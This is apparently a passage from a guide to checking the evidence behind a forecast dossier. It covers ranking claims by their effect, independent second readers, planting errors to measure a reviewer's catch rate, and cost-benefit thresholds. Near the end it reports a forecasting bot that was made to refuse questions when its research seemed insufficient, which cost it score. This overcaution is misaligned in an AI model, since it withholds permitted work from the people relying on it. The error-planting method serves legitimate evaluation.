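To rank the claims, the reviewer removes each one in turn and recomputes the estimate. Suppose the water dossier starts from a base rate of 10% and includes three claims with likelihood ratios of 4, 1/2 and 1.5. The odds are 1/9 × 4 × 1/2 × 1.5 = 1/3, a probability of 25%. The base rate can't be removed, so in the table the reviewer replaces it with 6%, another figure the analyst could defend.

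| Claim | Likelihood ratio | Estimate without it | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders reached several utilities' control systems | 4 | 8% | −17 |
| A law now requires utilities to take control systems offline | 1/2 | 40% | +15 |
| The base rate is 10% | – | 16% | −9 |
| A ransomware group has named water utilities as targets | 1.5 | 18% | −7 |

The other claims in the dossier might be background with a likelihood ratio of 1, so removing them would not change the forecast. A reviewer who follows the ranking checks the claims about the intruders and the law first. If the reviewer instead checks 10 of 60 claims at random, there is a 17% chance of checking the claim about the intruders and a 2.5% chance of checking both.

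The ranking has to include claims that lower the estimate. If the intruder claim fails, the estimate falls from 25% to 8%. If the "law" also turns out to be only a bill, the estimate rises to 14%. A reviewer who checked only the claims that raise the estimate would leave the estimate at 8%.

Chen and colleagues calculate the same kind of ranking automatically. When their system gave Georgia an 80% chance of winning a rugby championship, the official tournament page contributed 36 percentage points, and the next most important item changed the forecast by 8 points. A reviewer with time for only one check could start with the tournament page. However, Chen and colleagues did not test whether checking the top items finds more errors or improves the forecast.

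An experiment with AI reviewers gives some reason to expect that targeted checks find more errors than random ones. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) planted one wrong figure in each of several financial briefs and let Claude Sonnet 5.5 look up a limited number of figures. With one lookup, it checked the planted figure 32% of the time, compared with 15% expected from a random choice. The experiment had only 25 faulty briefs at each limit, and the reviewer chose figures by its own judgment, without a ranking by effect.

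*AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) proposes a priority score that rises with a claim's importance and uncertainty and falls with the effort needed to check it. The score is untested, but the idea is sensible. In the water example, a checker might start with the law, even though the intruder claim has a larger effect, because checking the law's status takes minutes.

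Removing claims one at a time can understate how much the forecast depends on a shared source. If two articles repeat one agency statement and each has a likelihood ratio of 2, removing one article halves the odds, but removing the statement removes both articles and cuts the odds to a quarter. The reviewer should therefore group claims by origin before ranking them. Chen and colleagues found that keeping one item per source improved the Brier score from 0.230 to 0.206.

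The ranking also depends on the reviewer's own likelihood ratios, and checking a few low-ranked claims at random can reveal a misjudged ratio. The ranking leaves out any evidence the search missed, and the second search is the main protection against that.

### The second reader and the new estimate

The second reader should receive the claim and its source without the first reader's verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts tended to rely too much on a model's verdict when it was shown with the model's reasoning or confidence. Showing them two opposing verdicts seemed to prevent this, although they may have ignored both.

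Withholding the model's verdict from a checker removes useful help when the verdict is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly. People who worked on parts of the question without seeing the model's answers did not get that benefit, but they showed less sign of over-relying on the model. For the few claims that determine an estimate, an independent reading is probably more important than the lost help.

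If the two readers disagree, they should exchange evidence. *DeepFact* tested PhD-level specialists on claims from research reports in their own fields, with known-answer claims hidden among the rest. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They then compared an AI agent's evidence with the existing verdict and decided which was stronger, and after four rounds accuracy reached 90.9%. The agents also improved between rounds, so the specialists' new role can't explain the whole gain, but the result suggests that people are better at settling a documented dispute than at checking a claim from scratch.

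After the recheck, the reviewer sets the likelihood ratio of every failed claim to 1 and recomputes. A failed claim can also affect entries that depend on it. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses the rule that an intermediate claim can be no more secure than the weakest claim it depends on. For example, if the count of past attacks fails, a base rate calculated from it fails too, and the reviewer needs a different base rate.

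The intruder claim's ratio changes from 4 to 1, not 1/4, because a failed claim is not evidence for its opposite. Only a source reporting that a thorough search found no intruders could justify a ratio below 1, and it would need its own entry.

### Planting errors to measure a reviewer

A team can estimate how many errors its reviewer misses by planting some. Suppose a colleague adds ten false claims to a dossier and keeps a private list of them. The reviewer catches six of the ten and also finds three genuine errors. The catch rate is 60%, so the dossier had an estimated 3/0.6 = 5 genuine errors, of which about two remain. The colleague removes all the planted claims before anyone uses the dossier.

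This calculation assumes that genuine errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If the reviewer catches only 30% of genuine errors, there were ten of them, and seven remain. Ten planted claims also give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. The 95% confidence interval for 6 caught out of 10 runs from 26% to 88%, so the total number of genuine errors could be anywhere from 3 to 11 even if the assumption holds.

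Planted errors are often too easy to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, discarded a first set because AI models caught nearly all of them. In the final version, with 100 errors in ten psychology papers, the best system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. Litvak points out that scaling up the number of caught errors by the catch rate doesn't work for errors like these, because if the reviewer never catches a type of error, there is nothing to scale up.

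The catch rate can also vary greatly between types of error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one AI reviewer found 53% of planted numerical errors in astrophysics papers but only 9% of planted citation errors. A team that planted only wrong numbers and assumed the same catch rate for citations would have overestimated it about sixfold. The planted errors should therefore include the kinds that matter in a dossier, such as a cited page that is on topic but doesn't contain the claim, an outdated stage for a bill, and a rate given for the wrong period.

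The test should also count false alarms. Experts in *EduPanel* (2026), who reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct ratings. At those rates, a reviewer checking 60 claims, 6 of them wrong, would flag about three of the errors and five sound claims. A second check on flagged claims would keep reviewers from throwing out good evidence.

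### What bot makers learned about added structure

A procedure with eight steps may be worse than a simple one. After its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus asked the makers of forecasting bots what lessons they had for others, and 37 replied. Several said that adding roles and structure had hurt performance. One placed 20th the previous autumn with a simple bot, then added several components and fell to about 63rd. Another started with 13 model roles and cut them to two, because the extra roles added cost and delay without a matching gain in accuracy.

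Most of these makers had not tested each change separately, so they can't be sure what caused the decline. They had also mostly added extra models and ways of adjusting the final probability, while this procedure compares claims with outside records. Several makers said research quality was the main limit on their bots, which supports spending effort on the evidence. One said the most effective change was to count a base rate and fix it before the model saw any news.

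However, the survey found no evidence that careful habits were enough to win. Among about 40 bots, performance had no clear correlation with the use of explicit base rates (0.02) or extensive manual review of outputs (0.00). None of the 33 features Metaculus examined was significant after correction for multiple tests. A sample this small could easily miss a moderate benefit.

One of the failed additions made the bot that fell to 63rd refuse to forecast when its research was insufficient, and its maker thinks the missed questions lowered its score. A reviewer who deletes every claim that isn't fully verified could make a similar mistake. The maker also advised making one change at a time and measuring its effect. A team can do this by recording how much each checking step changes the estimate and dropping steps that never change it.

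### When the full procedure is worth its cost

Checking every claim is rarely practical. At 15 minutes each, 60 claims take 15 hours, and *DeepFact* notes a single difficult claim can take hours. The ranking reduces the work and shows whether more checking could change the decision. Suppose an insurer will refuse cover if the risk is above 20%. The estimate of 25% would fall below 20% if the intruder claim, the base rate or the ransomware claim failed, so all three need a careful check. If the threshold is 5% instead, no single failure in the table would change the decision, and a quick review is probably enough.

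Checking is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents is greater than the effort it takes. In Lijo's experiment, a full check took 27 minutes and a missed error wasted 10 hours, so checking was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. If the full procedure for a dossier takes five hours and prevents a wrong decision one time in twenty, it is worth doing when a wrong decision would be worse than losing 100 hours of work. By that measure, it is clearly worth doing for an insurance premium for a city's water system or a published estimate that other people will rely on, but usually not for a rough forecast for an internal discussion.

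The calculation requires a realistic error rate. When Lijo told AI reviewers that 3% of briefs were faulty, although the true share was 30%, they checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. None got through when the reviewers knew the true rate. A short run of good dossiers can also lead people to underestimate the error rate. After ten in a row without an error, the share of dossiers with an error could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 in a row without an error.

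For routine forecasts, a shorter version keeps the steps that take only minutes: making a neutral request, writing down an estimate first, checking the official record for any law that matters, and reading the one or two sources with the largest effect on the forecast. The full procedure makes most sense when an error would have serious consequences and the outcome that would reveal it is years away.
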